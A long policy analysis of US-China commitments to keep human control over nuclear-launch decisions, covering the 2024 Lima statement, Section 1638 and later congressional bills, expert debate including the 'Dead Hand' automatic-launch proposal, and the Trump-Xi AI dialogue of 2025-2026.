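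The broadest of the five texts are ones a president can withdraw on his own. Section 1638, which only Congress can repeal, doesn't require anyone to do anything, and it doesn't cover the information that reaches the president before he decides. It hardly overlaps with the Lima statement, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Section 1638 covers carrying that decision out. Nextgov was therefore wrong to describe the two as the same policy, and it also got the order of events wrong, although both texts reflect a general belief that no machine should start a nuclear war.

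Markey had asked for a law that would hold later presidents to the policy. Section 1638 would last, but it contained no ban. The October 2024 framework came closer to the policy he wanted, though Trump could cancel it at any time.

### What Congress did next

Congress did not return to human control of nuclear weapons in the next defence law. Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, after votes of 312–112 in the House and 77–20 in the Senate, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) examine the most notable of the law's nearly two dozen AI provisions, none of which concerns nuclear weapons. One provision sets up a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for AI as capable as people, with a report due to Congress by the end of January 2027. Another requires the Pentagon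 to tell the defence committees within 30 days whenever it waives its own rules on autonomous weapons.

Those rules are in Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2026 Democrats began to worry that the Pentagon would loosen the rules. Liang traces their concern to January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies supplying AI accept "any lawful use" of it. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to remove safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 5 June Trump told Hegseth to revise the directive within 90 days.

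Several Democratic senators introduced bills in response. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York wanted to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wanted to guarantee that "a human is on the switch to launch nuclear weapons", according to a press release from her office, which also said that the country "must win the AI race against China".

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced two bills, described in his office's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*. The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act would make the Pentagon study whether soldiers lose essential skills as they come to rely on AI. Its co-sponsor is Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. Kelly's office calls both bills "bipartisan solutions" but names no Republican backer for the other, the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act.

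That second bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Kelly introduced on 4 June, does not mention nuclear weapons. It covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. Commanders would have to be able to understand, supervise and stop such a weapon. The Pentagon's testing director would have to certify a weapon before the military could use it without human supervision, and the department would record failures and near misses, following the reporting systems that airlines and pilots use. Kelly left the Pentagon some discretion, because the design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and several of them only "when appropriate given system design".

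On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Small Wars Journal (2026) credited Kelly with the measure on human responsibility, but according to Liang its text mostly follows a bill by Reed and Chris Coons of Delaware and also includes large parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted the measure into the basic text. Its nuclear clause, which can't have come from Kelly's bill, would prohibit using AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft leaves out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) said the measure "essentially bans" AI from launching nuclear weapons.

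This draft would do what Markey and Lieu proposed in 2023. Its nuclear clause is closer to the Lima statement than Section 1638 is, because it covers the decision itself, and unlike the statement or Section 1638, it would be a binding prohibition. It is uncertain whether the draft will survive. The House committee's version is much less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November 2026 Congress had not agreed on a final bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats had by then won both chambers in the midterm elections. In its *Defense Readout* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects Reed, whose bill supplied most of the Senate text, to chair the Senate committee from January.

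### Both parties' votes

The votes for the 2024 law are poor evidence of enthusiasm for Section 1638, because members were voting on the whole defence budget. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* puts the total at $895.2 billion and notes that Congress had agreed on such a law for the 64th year in a row. A member who disliked one paragraph on AI was unlikely to vote against a pay rise for soldiers because of it, and a member who supported that paragraph might have voted no over something else. The summary lists eight measures under its heading on AI, and Section 1638 isn't one of them.

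The defence bill is also where AI measures have the best chance of passing. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of it. Markey's bill failed on its own, but a milder version of its idea passed as a small part of the defence bill, which Congress was going to pass anyway.

The better evidence of Republican support comes from before the final votes. Buck and three colleagues backed the 2023 bill, Republicans supported Lieu's amendment, and a Republican-led House committee adopted Biden's wording in 2024. A Republican majority in the Senate committee then accepted an outright ban in 2026. Very few Republicans in Congress seem to object to the principle, so disagreement with it is unlikely to explain the Select Committee's silence about Lima or the Republican attacks on the Woodside summit as a whole.

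Section 1638 depends on American officers and on congressional committees that can question them, so a member can support it while believing that Xi lies about everything. It also gave Beijing no meeting or photograph that a critic could call a concession. The Lima statement is only worth something if China means it, and Washington has no way to check. Congress made the same distinction elsewhere in the law. According to Liang, it restricted the admission of Chinese and Russian citizens to the national laboratories after April 2025. It also limited the sharing of data with Russia under the New START nuclear treaty, with exceptions for the national interest or if Russia resumed its own notifications, and asked for plans to load more warheads onto existing missiles more quickly.

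However, Section 1638 passed without much praise. Its sponsors in the defence committees barely publicised it, and the groups that had lobbied for it celebrated most loudly, while the Lima statement made headlines. Putting the principle into American law made it safe to support rather than popular, because members could vote for it without defending Xi or taking a position on whether Biden should have met him.

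## What did national-security specialists think the Lima statement was worth?

Almost every specialist who wrote about the Lima statement agreed that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about whether Xi's acceptance of that principle had changed anything. The answer depends partly on what China would have done without the statement, which nobody outside Beijing knows, and partly on what one expects AI to do in a nuclear crisis.

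### "Low-hanging fruit"

Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, had argued a year before Lima that such a promise would be easy to get. Ahead of the Woodside summit, he told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit" and that even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree not to let AI control nuclear weapons. He meant this as a reason to try, since he thought the two countries' interests were "murkier" on conventional weapons. But a sceptic can use the same observation to dismiss the Lima statement, because a promise not to let software launch missiles changes nobody's behaviour if neither government was going to do so anyway.

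Specialists who favour more agreements of this kind concede much of the point. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, says that governments have found the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons on its own "relatively easy to disavow", and that none has yet made a formal commitment.

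In a January 2026 column for the Indian newspaper Mint, Jake Sullivan admitted that the statement might sound like low-hanging fruit, but wrote that there is no such thing with the Chinese government, especially on weighty security matters. He said the sentence had taken more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, he wrote, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would visibly separate China's position from Russia's.

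Sullivan was defending his own work, but other evidence supports part of his account. The State Department had dropped a nuclear sentence from its 2023 declaration for fear of putting other governments off, and China had publicly declined to make the promise. The timing also fits, since a negotiation of more than a year must have begun by about the time of the Woodside summit, when Bonnie Glaser said the White House wanted to raise the subject. The negotiation probably took place mostly outside the Geneva meeting, because Reuters reported that the talks there "are not believed to have touched on nuclear weapons decision-making" (BusinessLIVE, 2024).

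The Lima statement was hard to negotiate but may still have done very little. Beijing may have held out because it suspected American motives, not because it wanted to automate its missiles. If so, the long negotiation overcame that suspicion without changing China's plans. Sullivan himself makes only the modest claim that the statement showed the two countries can manage risks together while competing over AI.

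### A way into arms control

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that the agreement was an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). Washington badly wanted some first step. Official talks about nuclear weapons had stalled, and Reuters reported a Pentagon estimate that China would probably have more than 1,000 operational nuclear warheads by 2030.

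Some outside analysts were hopeful as well. A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington treated the "surprise agreement" as a sign that China might now engage seriously on strategic arms, because Vladimir Putin's reckless talk of nuclear war had shaken it. This fits Sullivan's remark about Moscow. If China really did annoy Russia by agreeing with Biden, the statement would be better evidence of a change of attitude than a promise that did Beijing no diplomatic harm.

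On 19 November, three days after the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton of Strategic Command agreed with his interviewer, Kari Bingen, that China had declined arms control talks. CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024) records the event (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). An audience member asked whether Beijing would respect the Cold War understanding that neither side interferes with the other's missile-warning and communications satellites. Cotton said only that he hoped so, and that he would "love to have a dialogue" with his Chinese counterparts about where the lines were.

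The Lima statement looked little better after two years, a fairer test than three days. The Perry World House researchers note that the New START treaty with Russia expired in February 2026 without a successor. A review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended that May without agreement, and in July China tested another missile in the Pacific. The statement may have been a first step towards arms control with China, but no further step had followed.

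Researchers at Perry World House are still optimistic. They doubt that treaties in the Cold War style can work among three large nuclear powers, but they think AI in nuclear forces may now be one of the more promising subjects for agreement, because governments already worry about AI. They have started a project to find measures that Beijing might accept. They argue that armed forces absorb AI slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years, despite the usual objection that the technology changes too fast for any agreement to keep up.

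Chinese specialists have also suggested ways to build on Lima. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed that the two countries bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and work out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risk, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. The Straits Times reported Jiang's ideas in September 2026 in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, and noted that neither government had endorsed them.

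Chris McGuire doubts that the Lima statement can lead to much. He led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet decline. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both sides, and then signed two agreements within nine months, but China has never had such a scare. McGuire calls the nuclear pledge "a class of one" because he can't think of another military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

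The Center for AI Policy had made a similar distinction in the week after Lima. It argued that no country has a reason to renounce conventional autonomous weapons, because automation can give an army a decisive advantage on the battlefield, but that automating nuclear launch has less benefit and far more risk. The group thought it more realistic to hope that armies would test their autonomous conventional weapons until they behaved predictably. Even on nuclear weapons, it wanted the two governments to define autonomy and every nuclear state to join the commitment.

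The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another advocacy group, read more into Xi's words. The institute warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes his Lima commitment alongside speeches by other Chinese officials about the dangers of uncontrolled AI. The commitment belongs there, since Xi made it publicly and in person. But if McGuire and the Center for AI Policy are right that nuclear launch is an exceptional case, it is weak evidence of whether China would accept limits on the AI systems it is racing to build.

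### Would China keep its word?

After Woodside, critics told The Washington Times that Biden must not trust China to honour any AI deal. It is hard to find anyone who said the same about Lima, even though Xi made a specific promise there that came with no means of checking it.

McGuire writes that any agreement with China on AI safety would be "impossible to verify" and that China is unlikely to abide by one, yet he calls the nuclear statement "sensible and important". These views are consistent because he expects Beijing to cheat on an agreement that slows its effort to catch up with American AI, which the Lima statement doesn't do. Biden also gave up nothing in return, so if China broke its promise, the United States would be no worse off than if Xi had never made it, unless American officials had come to rely on it.

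Cotton had expressed some distrust before the promise was made. He told reporters in August 2024 that American forces prohibit the use of AI to authorise nuclear operations but that China and Russia may not, according to The Washington Times (2024). When Bingen raised the Lima statement with him in November, he talked about his own command and did not say whether he believed Xi.

Checking is difficult, as Sullivan concedes in his column. Missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, he writes, but inspectors can't count algorithms, and it is hard to tell what they can do. Beijing has the same problem with Washington. Discussing a speech Cotton gave that October, 404 Media, a technology news site, observed that "AI" describes many different systems and that much of nuclear command is secret, so outsiders could hardly tell what he was promising.

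Each government could also keep the promise as it understands it and still alarm the other. Jiang has asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries don't use identical language to justify different levels of automation. The worry is reasonable, given how narrowly China defines autonomous weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, The Straits Times reported. Neither government would break the Lima statement by doing this, and Saalman still considered its principle an important point of agreement.

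Many people in government distrusted Beijing, including Republicans on the Select Committee and members of both parties on the commission that reported to Congress that same week. Their distrust centered on dialogues, trade and technology. Hawks seem to have thought that China's own interest would probably lead it to keep its promise on human control of nuclear weapons, or that the promise wasn't important enough to attack.

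### The warning before the decision

The most substantial criticism came from John Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who welcomed the statement as "encouraging" but thought it distracted attention from a harder problem. Shanahan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that using AI in and around the nuclear forces could give leaders false confidence in the information they base a decision on. He considers automated launch one of the gravest risks, but also a well-understood one that governments can easily forbid.

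Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and control systems, and that many ordinary sensors, intelligence tools and networks feed into them or could. A small error in one model might spread from system to system and grow. People under stress and short of time tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias, so they may not catch the error. An enemy could also plant false information, such as a fake recording of a leader announcing an attack.

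Shanahan worries especially about AI outside the official nuclear system, because a president might not know that it had influenced his briefing. An analyst could use a chatbot to summarise reports on Chinese troop movements, and the summary could shape an assessment that ends up in a nuclear plan. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its launch systems, but he thought AI was "all but certain" to spread through neighbouring systems.

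A president could make the launch decision himself and still start a nuclear war in answer to an attack that never happened. Software that had taken over reading data from the warning satellites and radars might report missiles rising from the Pacific. The officers on duty couldn't see how it reached that conclusion and would have no time to find out. They would tell the president that the system was highly confident, and he would have less than ten minutes to approve or refuse a launch. The alarm could have come from a flaw in the software or a false signal from an enemy.

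A good record wouldn't make the alarm trustworthy. If the software never missed a real attack and gave one false alarm every ten years, while a real attack came once a century, ten of its eleven alarms in a century would be false. The figures are invented, but most of any detector's alarms will be false when the event it is meant to detect is rarer than its false alarms. This is why the American system relies on two kinds of sensor that work differently. The second source is no longer much of a check if one program interprets both, or if software has already led the officers to expect an attack.

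The president's part in this example satisfies the Lima statement because a human made the decision. It also satisfies Section 1638, which concerns the execution of his order and supports using AI in early warning as long as the military takes care. The 2023 bill by Edward Markey and Ted Lieu would probably have allowed it too, since no autonomous system launched anything, although the sponsors might have argued that a president who can't question the alarm lacks meaningful control. Only the 2022 commitment and the Biden administration's October 2024 framework apply to the warning itself, because they cover actions that inform the decision. The arrangement meets that standard if the officers check the alarm against an independent source and can overrule it, but not if they merely pass it on.

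Even the broader commitment is limited. Shanahan notes that the 2022 paper doesn't mention AI, and he says the international consensus is one of principle, not practice. He wants senior officials to study how AI in ordinary military systems might affect nuclear decisions, and to require disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued in 2026 that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems, because a government under such an attack might be unable to tell a malfunction from an order.

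Those who want AI in the process answer that it could also correct human mistakes. In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a northern naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, so during the crisis American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without using evidence they already had that nuclear warheads were there. O'Brien thinks software that connected such facts at once would be invaluable.

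Cotton made a similar argument at the CSIS event. He said that without AI his command would waste terabytes of data that could help its planners. He also said that if the president asked for a plan, he would like to offer options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

O'Brien and Shanahan could both be right, because their examples allow different amounts of time. The Cuban crisis lasted for days, long enough for an analyst to check a program's findings. Nobody can do that in the minutes after a launch warning, and a program that works faster than people may just make its mistakes sooner. Cotton's wish for options within minutes falls between these two cases. Such options would give the president more time to think but also make him depend more on a plan that software had helped to prepare.

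Shanahan's concern had some support in government. Biden officials had written it into the 2022 commitment and the October 2024 framework, and Kirsten Gillibrand later tried to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The concern had less influence on the military's plans. Most of the uses Cotton favoured, such as sorting intelligence and tracking the state of his forces, come before the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan sees the danger at that earlier stage, which the Lima statement does not restrict.

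### The case for an automatic response

A few specialists think the principle of human control is a mistake. Adam Lowther, a deterrence scholar, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel, have proposed that the United States build a system that could order nuclear retaliation by itself. They have made the case twice, in articles that don't mention the Lima statement.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, begin with the shrinking time a president has to respond to an attack. In the 1950s Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and an engineer they quote thought a hypersonic cruise missile, flying at about five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. An enemy who believes the president can't respond in time may be tempted to strike first, and deterrence depends on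 preventing that belief.

They considered several remedies. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike, but it would then have to accept a great many American deaths before it answered. It could plan to attack first when intelligence showed a strike was coming, which they called contrary to American values. It could put fast missiles near Russia and China in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control, but that plan would fail if one country refused. The remaining option was an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response the president had approved in advance. They were tentative about it in 2019, calling AI "no panacea" and pointing out that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way.

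By 2024 they had become much more confident. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks, a website for military specialists, describes how the system would work. In peacetime the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each, which officials would enter into the system. In manual mode the software would analyse warning data and show him the option closest to what he had chosen, and he would decide. In a crisis he could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy he had done so. The software would then identify an incoming attack, match it to one of his chosen responses and authorise the launch.

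The name comes from Perimeter, the Soviet system known in the West as the Dead Hand. Once Soviet leaders activated it, Perimeter kept in constant contact with them. If it lost contact, it was designed to launch missiles that would transmit launch codes to the surviving nuclear forces, on the assumption that an American strike had killed the leaders. According to the 2019 article, a former commander of Russia's missile forces has said the system has been improved and still works. So Wang's claim that nobody wants machines in control needs some qualification, although the Soviet leaders meant to turn Perimeter on only if they feared losing command.

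The argument for automatic launch goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a "little black box" that would launch if an enemy took a specified action. According to another essay in War on the Rocks, each side in a confrontation may keep pushing because it doubts the other will act. If the response is automatic and the enemy knows it, the enemy has no doubt to test, so the dangerous period should be shorter.

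Lowther and McGiffin also complain that American presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would have to decide how to respond to an attack without having practised. Choosing responses calmly beforehand might be better than choosing them for the first time under pressure, in ten minutes. A government could adopt that part of their proposal without automating anything.

The first reactions to the 2019 article were hostile. In *Strangelove redux*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) summed up the article's solution as giving AI "control over the launch button". O'Brien's longer reply, published within a month of the article, challenges its account of the threat. He explains that Russia's new hypersonic glide weapon flies more slowly than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long distance, which gives the president more warning. Cruise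 missiles off the American coast were already a danger during the Cold War. In any case, the United States always has missile submarines at sea that could retaliate after a surprise attack on Washington.

His other objection is that the data might be unreliable, because an enemy would try to deceive American sensors before a war and destroy them once it began. A Go program always knows where the pieces are, but a nuclear system would have to act on reports that might be false or missing. O'Brien concludes that AI should help people decide but should not make the decision. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* quotes an official at a military conference who made a similar point about data, saying that AI is "only as good as the data that is fed into it".

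In 2024, Lowther and McGiffin offered a partial answer, in which several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the system reported a finding, and a person would step in if they disagreed. This would catch some errors, but algorithms trained on the same archive of warning data might make the same mistakes. The human check also works only if someone is available and has time to think, and automatic mode exists because there may be no such person.

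Lowther and McGiffin deny that their system would give AI the authority to decide, since it would carry out choices the president had already made. On that reading, even the automatic mode might comply with the Lima statement, which doesn't define human control. But the president would have chosen the response in advance, for a hypothetical attack, and software alone would judge that a real one was happening. The table compares their automatic mode with two ways of using AI for early warning.

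| Arrangement | Lima statement | 2022 commitment | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises the alarm, officers check it independently and the president decides | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Software alone assesses the attack and the president approves a launch | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied, if the military takes care |
| Software matches the attack to a response chosen earlier and authorises the launch | Disputable | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

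The automatic mode conflicts with Section 1638 because no person would act to carry out the order. O'Brien suggests that a president could decide in advance more simply by sending submarines to sea with a letter of last resort, which tells the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. The president's decision could still take effect after his death, but an officer would have to read the letter and obey it.

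Strategic Command publicly rejected automatic launch. In October 2024 Cotton said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*). Some people took his enthusiasm for AI in the same speech to mean the opposite. In November, when Bingen asked him about AI and mentioned the Lima statement, he said they had misread him. *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) also reported his assurance that his headquarters would never have a WOPR, the computer that controls America's missiles in the 1983 film *WarGames*. In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", as Shanahan records.

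Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, reposted Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 article on its website, which shows some military interest but not official support. No senior American official has publicly backed automatic mode, and both Biden and the Congress that passed Section 1638 took the opposite position. Manual mode is much closer to current policy. Cotton also wanted software that would quickly give the president options, although he didn't propose recording the president's preferences beforehand.

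## Did similar commitments fare differently under Trump?

Jake Sullivan asked the officials who replaced his team in January 2025 to continue the AI talks, but they showed little interest. By November 2026, Donald Trump had agreed with Xi to hold AI talks and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Trump had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions. These promises are close enough to Biden's to allow a rough test of whether Republican critics objected to discussing AI with Beijing or mainly to Biden. Those who objected to the talks themselves had as much reason to object in 2026 as in 2023.

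### Four meetings in thirteen months

Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in their trade war when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, but they announced no AI dialogue. They met again in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, during the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI, and the South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on the subject.

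On CNBC, Bessent defended AI talks with China as a benefit of being ahead in AI. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Before Geneva, Biden's officials had presented their talks as a response to danger, comparing them to Cold War efforts to avoid a nuclear war. Bessent's argument is easier for a Republican audience to like.

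Trump then gave the AI talks to the people who negotiate on trade. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the existing economic and trade consultations in September, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says they agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents and to hold another round before the end of the year. UDN counts this as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, which leaves out the Geneva meeting.

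Biden's officials refused to discuss chips in the safety talks, while the Chinese officials in Geneva mostly wanted to discuss them. Under Trump, the same two men were responsible for tariffs and AI safety, which made it easier to trade a promise on one subject for a concession on another. No one has shown that such a trade took place, and three days before the November summit the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips.

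Xi came to the White House on 24 September, and late the next night the administration published a fact sheet on the results. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported for Axios that a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would discuss "risks and benefits", with its next meeting by November. The two governments would also create a channel for AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be, or what the governments would have to tell each other. The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but Xinhua, China's state news agency, was still writing "artificial intelligence" two months later.

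By then Xi was the one pressing for safety. The Chinese readout from Woodside had not mentioned AI risk, and in Geneva the Americans had complained about China's "misuse" of AI. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent "misuse and abuse" of the technology. In the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urges AI safeguards while Trump "resists curbs".

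Bessent's description of the dialogue closely resembled the Biden administration's language. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", much as Adrienne Watson had justified the Geneva meeting in 2024 as part of "responsibly managing competition".

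UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next session, but whether they met that day is unconfirmed. If they did, Trump's dialogue reached a second session about ten weeks after the first, while Biden's never had one. Helen Toner said the real verdict on the Geneva meeting would be whether the talks continued, and by that measure Trump's officials had at least set a date.

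### An agreement that only one side described

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence "may be too super".

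None of the written statements issued after the talks contained the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), comes close in one sentence, where Xi says the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions.

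After Lima, the two governments published almost the same sentence, so both had to stand by it. The Shenzhen understanding rests on a television interview with one American official. Xi's remark is compatible with what Bessent described, and Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but Beijing could deny the military part without contradicting anything it has published.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met as a group on 19 November and reaffirmed in a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used that sentence in 1985. Repeating an old statement is much easier than writing a new rule about AI, which may be why the leaders did not put the AI rule in writing.

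The understanding Bessent described covers far more than the Lima statement, which concerns only nuclear weapons, but he worded it in three ways. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". When his interviewer asked how this fitted with the AI race, he said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The table applies each version to four hypothetical cases.

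| Case | Humans involved in "any" military decision | AI not autonomous in "major" actions | A human needed to launch a "major" operation | Lima statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches a nuclear missile by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A general orders an offensive, and software then chooses and strikes every target | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Doesn't apply |
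| A patrolling drone destroys one truck without asking anyone | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Doesn't apply |
| An officer approves each target the software proposes after a few seconds' look | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Doesn't apply |

The first version would rule out much of what both armed forces are building, and the third would rule out very little, since generals would order their own offensives anyway. Bessent's word "involved" is also weaker than Lima's "human control", because the officer in the last row is certainly involved. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, and they still have to decide which operations are "major".

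In 2023 the South China Morning Post wrongly reported that Biden and Xi were about to ban AI from autonomous weapons, and Bessent was now making a looser version of that claim. Chris McGuire has argued that nuclear launch is the only military use of AI both governments would willingly give up. The Shenzhen understanding proves him wrong only if the strictest version of it is accurate.

The Pentagon's plans make it unlikely that the Trump administration promised Xi that a person would take part in every military decision. On 30 September Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). In June Trump had ordered Hegseth to revise the directive that requires human judgment over the use of force, and the administration was preparing to relax that rule.

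### The same Republicans under another president

John Moolenaar offers the closest comparison, because he chaired the Select Committee before both the Lima and the Shenzhen meetings. In November 2024 he told Biden to stand up to Beijing and said nothing in favour of talks. On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen summit, Margaret Brennan of CBS News asked him whether the administration had told his committee its plans for the three-way talks on nuclear weapons. According to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he answered "No", then said it was "important that the president meet with these leaders" and "in everyone's interest to decrease the risk involving nuclear weapons," although he expected no agreement.

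Raja Krishnamoorthi had made nearly the same argument for Biden, that talking to an adversary is worthwhile even if it produces no immediate results. The contrast with 2024 is imperfect. Brennan asked Moolenaar directly about the meeting, whereas in 2024 he chose his own subjects and might have said the same about Biden if asked. He was also discussing nuclear talks, not the AI dialogue, and Bessent had not yet announced the military understanding.

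The White House had apparently told Moolenaar nothing about its plans, and he did not object. The committee's Democrats had complained in October 2025 that Congress had not been consulted.

Under Trump, Republicans were also less critical, in one respect, of executives' meetings with Xi. In 2023 Mike Gallagher mocked the American executives who dined with Xi, and the committee posted their names. In May 2026 Trump took Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, to Beijing. Huang resigned that November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American security services reportedly suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, an accusation China's foreign ministry calls "groundless". Moolenaar called Huang's conduct "a direct threat to our national security". But when Brennan asked why Republicans weren't criticising Trump for taking Huang, Moolenaar said that Trump had thought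 it would help the negotiations and that "people in history can question that".

He then accused the Commerce Department of failing to enforce export controls. His staff published the interview as the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), under a headline about Nvidia and Huang. On 16 November, the day after the interview aired, the department barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying, "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." In a 2023 letter, Gallagher had accused Biden of delaying measures against China to get meetings. Moolenaar had less reason to repeat that charge against Trump, whose administration issued the chip rule three days before a summit.

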